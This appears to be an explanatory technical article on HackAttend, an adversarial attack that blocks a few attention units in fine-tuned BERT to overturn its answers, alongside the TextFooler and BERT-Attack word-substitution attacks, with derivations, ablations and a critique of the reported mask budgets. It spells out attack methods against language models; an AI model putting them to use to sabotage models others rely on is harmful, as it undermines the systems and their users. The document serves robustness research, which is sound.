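# Adversarial attacks on the attention scores of pre-trained transformer language models

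## Self-attention, masks and attacks on text models

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its central operation, self-attention, computes a score for every pair of words in a text, and these scores set how much each word draws on each of the others. An adversarial attack on attention scores leaves the text unchanged and switches off a few of these pairings to make the model answer wrongly. *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents HackAttend, an attack of this kind on BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. HackAttend takes its measures of success and part of its method from earlier attacks that reword the text.

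### How self-attention works

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. BERT's input embedding is the sum of three parts: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Every input begins with a special classification token, and the model classifies the whole text using that token's final vector.

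At each self-attention step, the network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what to match in other tokens, the key what other tokens can match it on, and the value what the token passes along once matched. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures the match. Vaswani and colleagues divide this product by √d, where d is the number of components in the key vector. They do so because the dot product has variance d if the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the scaling, a large d therefore produces large products, which push the next operation into a region where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

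The scaled product is the attention score for that pair. The next operation, softmax, exponentiates all the scores in a row and divides each by the row's total. The results are attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1. A token's output is then the average of all the value vectors, weighted accordingly. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, one row per token, the whole computation is

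$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

For a text of n tokens, QKᵀ is an n × n table of scores. The attention mask M has the same shape and holds 0 where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is blocked. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a blocked pair gets a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask blocks the first pair, the weights become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Blocking one pair changes the whole row because softmax divides the blocked token's weight among the other tokens in proportion to the weights they already had.

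Masks are a standard part of transformers. Vaswani and colleagues used one to stop a text-generating model from drawing on words that come later than the one it is producing. BERT uses context on both sides, so it doesn't need that mask, but it does need one for padding. Graphics processors handle inputs in batches of equal-length sequences, so the software pads the shorter ones with empty tokens. If a five-token sentence shares a batch with an eight-token one, the last three columns of its attention score matrix are set to minus infinity, so the padding contributes nothing. This mask encodes only the length of the text, and every part of the network uses the same one.

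One table of weights can express only one pattern of pairings. Transformers therefore run several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices, and combine their outputs. The heads and a small feed-forward network form a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. BERT-base, the smaller of Devlin and colleagues' two main models, has 12 layers of 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. An input sequence therefore produces 144 attention matrices. Each cell of a matrix is one attention unit, the link from one token to another in one head. A sentence of 25 tokens has 625 units per matrix and 90,000 in all. A sequence of 128 tokens has 16,384 per matrix and nearly 2.4 million in all.

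### Fine-tuning and the four test tasks

Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the tokens and training the network to predict them. This "masking" replaces words in the text and is unrelated to the attention mask. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task by adding a small output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled examples, which took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single cloud processor.

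For classification, the new layer turns the classification token's final vector into one probability per label. For multiple choice, Devlin and colleagues joined the question text to each option in turn, ran each combination through BERT as a separate sequence, computed one score for each, and applied a softmax across the scores. A question with four options therefore requires four sequences and 576 attention matrices.

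Liong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four datasets and attacked the resulting models. The easiest dataset is SST-2, the version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in which the model classifies a short text as positive or negative. "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" is a negative example.

*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) tests the understanding of dialogue with 10,197 questions from English exams for Chinese learners, each with three options. In one dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day and a man replies that his birthday comes in two days. The reader must choose the date of his birthday from 25, 26 and 27 December. About 85% of the questions, including this one, need information from more than one sentence. Human annotators answered 95.5% of a test sample correctly.

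Each HellaSwag item is a description with one correct ending and three wrong ones. In one item, a bearded man talks to a camera and makes faces. In the correct ending he holds up a razor and starts shaving, and in one of the wrong ones he eats food on a ladder. People score 95.6%, but Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) designed *HellaSwag* to be hard for machines. They had a language model write the wrong endings, then repeatedly trained a larger version of BERT to spot them and replaced the ones it spotted. This filtering partly explains BERT-base's low scores on the dataset.

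ReClor consists of logical reasoning questions from graduate admission tests such as the LSAT. One passage reports that where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always use them have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce collisions. The correct answer explains this by stating that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law does not require it. In *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gave 100 of the questions to ten graduate students, who averaged 63%.

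The table sets the chance level of each task beside the accuracy that Liong and colleagues measured for their fine-tuned models before any attack.

| Dataset | Options | Chance, % | BERT-base, % | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 50 | 93.9 | 25.2 |
| DREAM | 3 | 33 | 64.7 | 75.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 39.6 | 86.7 |
| ReClor | 4 | 25 | 51.8 | 125.1 |

BERT-base comes close to mastering only SST-2. On HellaSwag it scores less than 15 points above guessing. Its ReClor score overstates its ability to reason. When Yu and colleagues removed the passage and the question and left only the four options, BERT-base got 47.2% on the validation questions, against 54.6% with the full text. They then set aside the test questions that such options-only models consistently answered correctly, and BERT-base scored 28.2% on the rest. That score is somewhat low because BERT was one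 of the models used to select those questions. Even so, many of its correct answers on ReClor seem to depend on quirks of wording in the options, so an attack that overturns one of them has not necessarily disrupted any reasoning.

Liong and colleagues report a maximum sequence length of exactly 128 tokens for DREAM, HellaSwag and ReClor, although some DREAM dialogues run to more than a thousand. This suggests that they cut inputs off at 128 tokens. Their reported average for ReClor is 125, so the cut probably removed text from many of its questions.

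### Adversarial examples and how to score them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, while a person would still give the original answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that the model's prediction change and that a similarity score between the original and altered texts stay above a threshold. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient of the model's error and change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words are discrete, so a word-level attack has to search through possible replacements.

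Three measures recur in this literature. Take a model that answers 160 of 200 test questions correctly. Its clean accuracy is 80%. An attacker works through those 160 questions and manages to turn 120 of the answers wrong, so the attack success rate is 120/160, or 75%. Forty correct answers are left out of 200, a robust accuracy of 20%. In general,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

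The same 75% success rate would reduce a model's accuracy from 40% on clean inputs to 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Robust accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker knows the right answer and keeps trying alterations until one makes the model answer incorrectly.

### Two attacks that reword the text

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker submits texts and receives predictions with confidence scores.

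1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label drops. (If the deletion alone flips the prediction, the rise in the new label's score counts as well.) It then discards function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Propose substitutes. Starting with the most important word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word embeddings built for that purpose. It keeps those with the same part of speech, and among them those that leave the sentence close enough in meaning to the original, as a separate sentence encoder measures it.
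3. Choose. If any surviving candidate changes the prediction, TextFooler takes the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence in the right label the most, and goes on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues' word-replacement attack cut BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of film-review sentences, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, a success rate of about 96%. When they replaced the same proportion of words at random, BERT still got 68.3% right on MR, so most of the drop there depended on the ranking step used to choose the words. The same difference between chosen and random targets appears with attention units.

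TextFooler's synonym list ignores context. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used a second copy of BERT to propose substitutes. Their attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. It then feeds the complete original sentence to the pre-trained BERT and takes the most probable tokens at each position. Leaving the word visible keeps the suggestions close to it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For words that BERT splits into fragments, the attack tries combinations of fragments and ranks them by how likely they are under the language model. It stops at the first substitute that flips the prediction. If none does, it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word.

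On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, BERT-Attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 model queries per review. TextFooler cut accuracy to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and needed 1,134 queries. In one negative review, BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot", and the model's prediction changed from negative to positive. TextFooler lowered accuracy more on the very short hypothesis sentences of SNLI. Retraining BERT on adversarial examples, a simple form of adversarial training, raised its accuracy under BERT-Attack from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI, a more varied dataset related to SNLI.

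By 2020, anyone who could query a fine-tuned BERT and see its scores could make it misclassify most inputs. It is less certain how many of these attacks left the correct answer unchanged. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time on MR (for examples aimed at an older type of network) and 85% of the time on SNLI. When Li and colleagues had people label original and altered texts, accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. They concede that the proposed words are sometimes antonyms of the original or unrelated to it. On inference tasks, where replacing one noun can change whether one sentence follows from another, a fair share of the recorded successes must be cases in which the correct answer changed or became unclear. An attack through the attention mask avoids this problem because it leaves every word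 in place, so the correct answer stays the same.

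## How an adversarial attention mask is built

For a 128-token text, each attention head has 16,384 attention units, so an attacker cannot try every combination. HackAttend instead estimates the harm from blocking each unit separately, then blocks those with the highest estimates together. Both the estimate and the cases where it is wrong follow from how softmax distributes weight.

### The effect of blocking one unit

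In one row of a head's attention matrix, let a be the weight on some token j, v the value vector of token j, and o the row's output. Token j contributes av to this weighted average, so the other tokens together contribute o − av. If an attacker blocks j, softmax divides all the other weights by 1 − a so that they again sum to 1. The new output is (o − av)/(1 − a), and it differs from the old one by

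$$\frac{o - av}{1-a} - o = \frac{a\,(o-v)}{1-a}$$

Blocking a token moves the output away from that token's value. The distance depends on the token's weight and on the gap between its value and the row's average. If the value equals the average, blocking the token does not change the output, even if its weight is large.

In BERT-base each value vector has 64 components per head, but single numbers are enough to show the effect of a mask. Suppose a row has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on tokens with values 1, −1 and 0. The output is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Blocking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to −0.75. Blocking the third token instead raises the first two weights to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the output rises only to about 0.33.

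### The gradient of a mask entry

The attacker tries to raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is, which training lowers. To describe how one head's output o affects the loss, let g be the gradient of the loss at o. Each component of g is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding component of o increases.

Now raise the mask entry for token j by a tiny amount. This has the same effect as raising the attention score, because the network adds the two together before the softmax. The weight on j grows at the rate a(1 − a). Every other weight shrinks, at a rate equal to a times its own size. Adding up what these changes do to the weighted average, the output moves at the rate a(v − o), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask entry m is

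$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = a\; g\cdot(v-o)$$

Blocking a unit changes the output, and multiplying that change by g gives a first estimate of the change in loss. This estimate equals the mask gradient with its sign reversed, divided by 1 − a. A unit with a strongly negative gradient is therefore worth blocking. More attention to its token would lower the loss, so the unit supports the right answer and removing it should raise the loss.

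The table shows this calculation for the example, assuming the loss falls by one unit for each unit the output rises (g = −1).

| Unit | Weight | Value | Output if blocked | Change in output | Mask gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.05 | −0.42 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1 | 0.86 | +0.56 | +0.39 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The three gradients sum to zero, as they do in every row, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. So if blocking some units in a row would hurt the model, blocking others would help it. An attacker who ranked units by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign would rank the first and second units here almost equally, even though blocking the second improves the prediction.

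Units with tiny weights have almost no gradient because the gradient includes the factor a. With 128 tokens, the average weight is below 0.01, and many weights are far smaller. Blocking a token with so small a weight has almost no effect unless its value is extreme, so a gradient near zero is correct.

Calculating the mask gradient takes little compute. One backward pass, the training step that computes gradients from the last layer to the first, gives the mask gradient for every attention unit in the model at once, and training software already computes it. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which describes attention routines for low-precision arithmetic, gives the gradient of the scores in exactly this form. An earlier routine, *FlashAttention* (2022), saves memory by computing the term g·o once per row from two short vectors.

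Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, tested a version of the estimate on six models that describe images, to find which heads draw on the image when the model produces a given word. When several units in one row are blocked, they add up the individual terms and divide by one minus the total blocked weight. In every model, the median rank correlation across words between this estimate and the measured effect of blocking the units was at least 0.999. However, they measured the effect at the same layer as the blocked head. In HackAttend, the effect of a mask in layer 2 has to pass through ten more layers before it reaches the answer, so a linear estimate is less reliable there.

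### Where the gradient misleads

HackAttend ranks units by the gradient alone, without dividing by 1 − a. This makes little difference for small weights but can reverse the ranking for large ones. Suppose a row puts 0.99 of its weight on a token with value 1 and 0.01 on a token with value −1. With g = −1, the gradient for the dominant unit is only about −0.02, one twentieth of the −0.42 in the earlier example. Yet blocking that unit lowers the output from 0.98 to −1, a fall of 1.98, which is nearly twice the fall in the earlier example. The gradient is small because softmax is almost flat when one token holds nearly all the weight.

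Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this error in practice. They used gradients to estimate which components of a language model matter for its prediction, then checked the estimates by replacing the components' activations. In Pythia-12B, the estimates were far too low for many queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a great deal. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network removed most of these errors. They also found that when a component's direct effect on the prediction nearly cancels its effect through later layers, a small error in estimating one of them can make an important component look irrelevant.

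Redundant tokens cause a different problem. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a row with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If either of the first two tokens is blocked, its weight goes to the other, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Blocking both sends all the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0. (A real softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the third token can always take over.) The gradient for each of the first two tokens is zero because its value v equals the output o, so a ranking that considers one token at a time would miss this pair, even though blocking both changes the output. Edin and colleagues reduce the problem by flattening the softmax weights during the backward pass, so that lower-weight tokens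 with different values enter the comparison.

An attacker could correct the first of these errors with almost no extra computation by dividing each gradient by 1 − a. HackAttend's results may therefore understate the damage that a mask of the same size can do.

### Masking compared with other changes to attention

Researchers interfere with attention in several ways, and the papers sometimes call all of them masking. Their effects differ, even on the three-token row.

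| Change to the first unit | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Block it before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Set its weight to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.30 |
| Lower its score by 0.1 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Remove the whole head | none | 0 |

Dropout, a standard training technique, sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero. When it zeroes a token's attention weight a after the softmax, the token's contribution av disappears and no other token takes over its weight. (Dropout usually also scales up the surviving weights, but by a fixed factor that doesn't depend on a, so it doesn't restore the sum of 1 in any particular row.) *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which Liong and colleagues cite as inspiration, draws the same distinction for the masks that a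 model learns during training. In those masks, as in HackAttend's, the blocked weight goes to other tokens. An attacker can exploit this, because blocking a token that supports the right answer also strengthens the tokens that support a wrong one.

The gradient describes exactly the effect of adding a small number to a score. Lowering the first score by 0.1 moves the output by 0.04, while blocking the unit moves it by 1.05. HackAttend uses the gradient at the current score to predict the effect of blocking, which sets the score to minus infinity. For a single unit, the formula shows that the head's output moves in exactly the direction the gradient indicates, and only the distance needs the factor 1/(1 − a). Any further error comes from the layers above.

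Removing a head is cruder than applying an attention mask. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's output by 1 or 0. A value of 0 removes the head's contribution for every token in the text, whereas an attention mask leaves the head running and changes its output.

Interpretability researchers also use minus-infinity masks, in a technique called attention knockout, to trace how information moves through a model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocked the last token of a factual statement from attending to the statement's subject across several neighbouring layers. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the models' predictions by up to 60%. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocked the links between a cultural item and the identity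 associated with it and, as a control, the links between that item and a different identity. Both papers chose which links to cut based on a hypothesis about the model, whereas HackAttend works without one and uses gradients to estimate which cuts will be harmful.

### The HackAttend algorithm

HackAttend attacks one text at a time. It needs the correct label, the model's output probabilities and internal gradients, and a separate mask for each attention head. BERT's heads all share one mask, so Liong and colleagues expand it into 144 masks, one per head.

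1. Run the model once with no units blocked, then run the backward pass and record the gradient of the loss for every mask entry. A small piece of added code, just before the softmax, captures the gradients.
2. Rank the layers by masking all the heads of one layer at a time. A layer whose removal makes the prediction wrong gets the top score. The other layers are ordered by how far the model's output probability falls.
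3. Take the highest-ranked layer and rank its heads in the same way, masking one head at a time.
4. Take the highest-ranked head and block the units that come first in the gradient ranking, up to the mask budget.
5. Run the model with this mask. If the prediction is wrong, stop and report success. Otherwise go on to the next head, and after the last permitted head, to the next layer.
6. If no permitted head is left, report failure.

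Steps 2 and 3 resemble TextFooler's ranking of words, but that approach would be too slow below the level of heads. Testing each unit of a single head separately would take 16,384 runs for a 128-token text. Using the gradient instead takes one backward pass.

The main experiments use a mask budget of 1%. Liong and colleagues describe it as a share of the tokens, but their worked example counts units. In that example, a text of 15 tokens has 225 units per head, and the attacker blocks the top two. At 128 tokens, the same budget allows 163 units per head. The number of units grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length lets the attacker block four times as many units in each head.

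The search greedily picks the most promising layer, then the most promising head, and never revises a choice. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. HackAttend doesn't shrink a successful mask, so if blocking one of the 163 units would have been enough, the other 162 stay blocked. The full version may search all 12 layers and all 12 heads in each, which makes at most 144 masks. A half-scale version searches at most six layers and six heads in each, or 36 masks.

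Some heads have gradients so close to zero that a ranking would be meaningless. For these, HackAttend instead uses what Liong and colleagues call the attention scores from the forward pass. They describe these scores elsewhere as normalised, so they presumably mean the attention weights after the softmax. The formula for the mask gradient suggests that this substitute should work when the gradients vanish because each row puts nearly all its weight on one token, since the largest weights are then the right units to block. If the gradients vanish because the values in the head are all alike, or because later layers don't use the head's output, blocking the largest weights achieves little, as would most other choices.

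Liong and colleagues credit the substitute to Michel and colleagues, but this seems to be a mistake. Michel and colleagues rank heads by the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to each head's switch, averaged over many texts. That measure is related to HackAttend's main ranking and doesn't judge importance by the size of the attention weights.

### What the description leaves open

The published description doesn't make clear whether masks accumulate. If masking the first head doesn't change the prediction, the attacker could remove that mask before moving to the second head or leave it in place. In the pseudocode by Liong and colleagues, each step masks the units of one head and doesn't mention earlier heads, which suggests that earlier masks are removed. But they measure the size of a mask by dividing the number of blocked units by the number of perturbed matrices, which would be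 pointless if that number were always one. They also say that ranking by attention weights may require perturbing more matrices to disrupt the path to a correct prediction, which also suggests that masks accumulate.

If each mask is applied on its own, 1% of one head is about 0.007% of all the attention units in BERT-base, and a success means that blocking units in a single head can change the answer. If masks accumulate, a success on the seventh attempt involves seven heads, and an attack that reaches every head blocks 1% of each. The gradients would also be out of date by then, because HackAttend computes them only once, before blocking anything.

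The paper is also unclear about which end of the gradient ranking the attacker uses. Its pseudocode selects the "largest" gradients, but a later comparison refers to ranking by "negative gradient". By the derivation above, the attacker should select the most negative gradients when the network adds the mask to the scores. If the gradient were instead taken with respect to the strength of blocking, the sign would reverse and the attacker should select the most positive ones. Masks built from the ranking succeed far more often than random masks, so the experiments probably used the end that harms the model.

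Liong and colleagues also do not say how they masked an entire layer or head during the ranking. Setting every score in a row to minus infinity doesn't work, because softmax would then divide zero by zero. Many programs use a large negative number instead, but adding it to every score in a row leaves the weights nearly unchanged, or makes them all equal if the number is so large that rounding erases the differences between the original scores. The natural solution would be to switch off the heads' outputs, as Michel and colleagues did.

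For multiple-choice questions, BERT processes each option as a separate sequence, and Liong and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker may block 1% of a head in every sequence. An attacker who can do so can lower the right option's score and raise the wrong options' scores at the same time, which makes it easier to change the model's answer than doing either alone.

### Counting the queries

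Liong and colleagues measure the effort of an attack in queries to the model, but their counts seem to leave out the runs needed to rank layers and heads. On SST-2, a variant that ranked the layers and heads but chose units at random almost never succeeded, and it averaged 143.6 queries, close to the maximum of 144 trial masks. Counting the ranking would add 12 runs for the layers and 144 for the heads, bringing a failed attack to about 300 queries.

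When Liong and colleagues kept the gradients but took layers and heads in random order, the average number of queries rose from 18.6 to 20.0 on DREAM and from 123.6 to 124.8 on SST-2, but fell from 8.8 to 8.3 on HellaSwag and from 7.3 to 5.5 on ReClor. The success rates hardly changed. Ranking the layers and the heads of the first layer takes 24 runs, far more than the one or two queries it saves on two of the four tasks. Most of HackAttend's effectiveness therefore comes from the choice of units within a head.

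### Gradients compared with attention weights

Liong and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing units on ReClor, with a mask budget of 1%. Both succeeded on every question that the model had answered correctly. Ranking by gradient took 7.3 queries on average, and ranking by attention weight took 22.8. Each query was slower with gradients, at 0.11 seconds against 0.08, but the queries still took less time in total, about 0.8 seconds against 1.8. If the ranking runs are included, gradients required at least 32 runs and weights at least 58, which narrows the gap to roughly two to one.

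ReClor is a poor test of the two methods because both reach the maximum success rate, so the results can't show which would do better on a harder target or with fewer units. The difference in queries is still consistent with the mask gradient. A large weight shows that a token contributes a lot to the output, but not whether it helps or hurts the right answer. In the three-token example, ranking by weight puts the second unit ahead of the third, even though blocking the second helps the model.

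The advantage of ranking by gradient rather than by weight is especially clear in the last layer. BERT's answer depends only on the classification token's final vector, so in each attention matrix of layer 12, only the row in which that token attends to the others can affect the answer. The gradients in all the other rows are exactly zero. Ranking by gradient therefore finds the right row, while ranking by weight spreads the blocked units over the whole matrix, with most of them in rows that have no effect.

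Because only one row of the head counts, a budget of 1% is larger than it sounds. For a text of n tokens, 1% of a head is n²/100 units, while a row has n. A ReClor sequence of 125 tokens allows 156 blocked units, which is more than the whole row, so the attacker can block every unit in it that supports the right answer and have some left over. A DREAM sequence of 75 tokens allows 56, about three quarters of the row, and an SST-2 sentence of 25 tokens allows 6, about a quarter. Liong and colleagues recorded successful attacks most often in layer 12 on every task except SST-2.

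### One sentence from SST-2

Liong and colleagues look most closely at the negative review "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience." HackAttend blocked one unit, the link from "a" to "emotional" in the tenth head of the second layer. Much of the freed weight went to "inconsistent", and the model's prediction changed from negative to positive. If BERT splits none of the words, the sentence has eight tokens, made up of five words, a full stop and two special tokens. Each head then has 64 units, so a 1% budget is less than one unit, and the attack must have rounded up.

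Liong and colleagues explain the result by saying that "emotional" carries the emotional cue and that the mask diverted the model to a less informative word, "inconsistent". But "inconsistent" is the criticism in this sentence, and reviewers use "emotional" as praise at least as readily as they use it as criticism. If the attention weights explained the decision, more weight on "inconsistent" should have made the model more confident that the review was negative.

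The mask gradient gives a less intuitive but safer explanation. Blocking the link changed a 64-number output for the token "a", and ten more layers processed that change before the model classified the sentence. Whether the change pushed the answer towards positive depends on g and the value vectors, which are not shown in a picture of attention weights. By layer 2, the vector at the position of "emotional" already contains information from the other words, so its value may not represent only that word's meaning. The sentence was probably also close to the model's dividing line between the two labels, since most attacks on SST-2 failed even after trying all 144 heads.

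## How small the mask can be, and what the success rates show

With a mask budget of 1%, HackAttend overturned nearly all of BERT-base's correct answers on three of the four tasks, and about a quarter on the fourth, the sentiment task SST-2. Liong and colleagues ran the full version of the attack, with up to 144 masks, and the half-scale version, with up to 36.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, % | Success, 144 heads, % | Robust accuracy, % | Success, 36 heads, % | Robust accuracy, % |
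|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 91.2 | 5.7 |
| HellaSwag | 39.6 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 1.3 |
| ReClor | 51.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | 27.4 | 67.8 | 10.2 | 83.8 |

In their abstract, Liong and colleagues summarise these results as a 98% success rate from perturbing 1% of the attention, but that is true only of the three multiple-choice tasks. On SST-2, the model correctly classified about 819 of the 872 development set sentences, and the full attack changed its answer on roughly 224 of those.

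Cutting the number of heads from 144 to 36 lowered the attack's success rate by 0.4 percentage points on ReClor, 3.2 on HellaSwag, 7.7 on DREAM and 17.2 on SST-2, where the attack lost nearly two thirds of its successes. The attacker gets another attempt with each head, and most of the successes on SST-2 came late. The reported query counts imply that a successful attack there needed about 70 masks on average, compared with 7 on ReClor. The SST-2 success rate with 144 heads therefore reflects what an attacker can achieve with many attempts, and a single well-chosen mask would succeed far less often.

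### Smaller budgets

Liong and colleagues then cut the budget to a tenth and a hundredth of its original size. They report mask size as a Hamming distance, the average number of blocked units per perturbed matrix. The table gives each success rate with this average in brackets.

| Dataset | 1% budget | 0.1% budget | 0.01% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 98.9% (611) | 91.2% (62) | 72.7% (5.7) |
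| HellaSwag | 99.9% (1,221) | 98.9% (122) | 92.5% (11.5) |
| ReClor | 100.0% (2,151) | 100.0% (213) | 84.9% (19.4) |
| SST-2 | 27.4% (9.3) | 6.4% (1.1) | 6.4% (1.0) |

These results are more striking than those at 1%. On DREAM, masks of about six units per head overturned nearly three quarters of the correct answers. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether the attack removes a failed mask before trying the next head. If it does, those six or so units are the whole disturbance. If it doesn't, a typical successful attack on DREAM at this budget masked about 160 units across about 27 heads, still a tiny part of the roughly 2.4 million units that BERT-base computes for a DREAM question.

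The two smaller budgets give the same result on SST-2 because they produce the same mask. For a 25-token sentence, 0.1% of a head is less than one unit, so the attack rounds up to one. The 6.4% is therefore the share of sentences, about 52 in all, for which blocking one unit per head is enough. The review "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" is one of them, but the typical SST-2 attack used nine units and failed.

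The smaller masks allowed on shorter texts do not explain why attacks succeed less often on SST-2 than on DREAM. Masking six units on DREAM succeeded far more often than masking nine on SST-2, even though six units are a much smaller share of a DREAM question's attention than nine are of an SST-2 sentence's.

### What "1%" measures

Three of the four reported Hamming distances are far too large for a budget of 1% of the n² units in a head. At the average lengths that Liong and colleagues report, this budget should allow about 57 units on DREAM, 75 on HellaSwag, 157 on ReClor and 6 on SST-2. The reported distance for SST-2 is 9.3, which is reasonably close given that its sentences vary from 4 to 55 tokens and the long ones raise the average of n² above the square of the average length. The distances for DREAM, HellaSwag and ReClor are 11, 16 and 14 times too large.

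Variation in length can't explain those three averages. They are all well above 163 units, which is the budget at the apparent maximum length of 128 tokens.

The figures also can't be running totals over all the heads the attack tried. On ReClor, ranking units by attention weight took about three times as many queries as ranking them by gradient, yet the Hamming distance was 2,151.3 both times. A running total would have roughly tripled. Masking all 12 heads of a layer at once would give numbers of about the right size on the multiple-choice tasks, but not on SST-2, where it would give about 76.

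The multiple-choice format suggests a better answer, because each option has its own sequence. In an online version of the paper, Liong and colleagues define the attention matrix as N × N, where N is the number of non-padding tokens in the input. If each of the k options has a sequence of n such tokens, a program that counted them all together would get N = kn and set the budget at 1% of (kn)². The table compares this with two alternatives.

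| Dataset | Sequences, k | Reported distance | 1% of n² | 1% of k × n² | 1% of (kn)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 3 | 611 | 57 | 170 | 510 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 1,222 | 75 | 301 | 1,203 |
| ReClor | 4 | 2,151 | 157 | 626 | 2,504 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Adding up the units of all the options (the fifth column) gives three multiple-choice figures that are too small by a factor of 3.4 to 4.1. Squaring the combined token count brings them within about 20%. On DREAM, where lengths range from 24 to 128 tokens, a standard deviation of 33 tokens would account for the remaining difference.

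ReClor fits less well. The predicted figure is already too high, and variation in length can only raise it. Shorter questions among the model's correct answers cannot fully explain the gap, because to bring the average down to 2,151 they would have to be so short that the overall average could not reach 125 tokens. Liong and colleagues label their length statistics "Test/Dev" and their results "dev", so the two may describe different sets of questions.

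This formula is a reconstruction from published averages, not one that Liong and colleagues state. Their code repository, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Self-Attention* (2024), lists an attack script, run_hackattend.py. The line in that script that converts the percentage into a number of units would show whether the formula is correct.

The size of the discrepancy doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Tokens in different options never attend to each other, so a head computes only k × n² units for a question. The reported masks are 3.4% to 4.1% of those units. If the attack placed them all in one option's matrix, they would be 11% to 16% of it. The "1%" on the multiple-choice tasks therefore seems to have been at least 3% or 4%, and the "0.01%" about 0.03% or 0.04%. The smallest masks are still very small, so the error weakens the headline claim more than the underlying finding.

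Only the classification token's rows count in layer 12, and they hold about 226 units on DREAM, 347 on HellaSwag and 500 on ReClor. The average mask at the 1% budget was two and a half to four times as large, so the budget hardly constrained the attack in that layer. On SST-2, the mask covered at most nine of the 25 relevant units. This difference could explain why successful attacks clustered in layer 12 on every task but SST-2. Liong and colleagues attribute this pattern to the last layer's role in handling long-range dependencies and global context.

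### How often random masks succeed

Liong and colleagues tested which parts of HackAttend contribute to its success by replacing them one at a time with random choices. The fully random baseline takes layers, heads and units in random order, with the same 1% budget and the same limit of 144 masks per input as the full attack. The figures are success rates in percent, and those involving random choices are averages over three runs.

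| Dataset | All random | Ranked heads, random units | Random heads, gradient-ranked units | HackAttend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 61.7 | 64.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| HellaSwag | 88.4 | 88.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ReClor | 77.9 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 27.3 | 27.4 |

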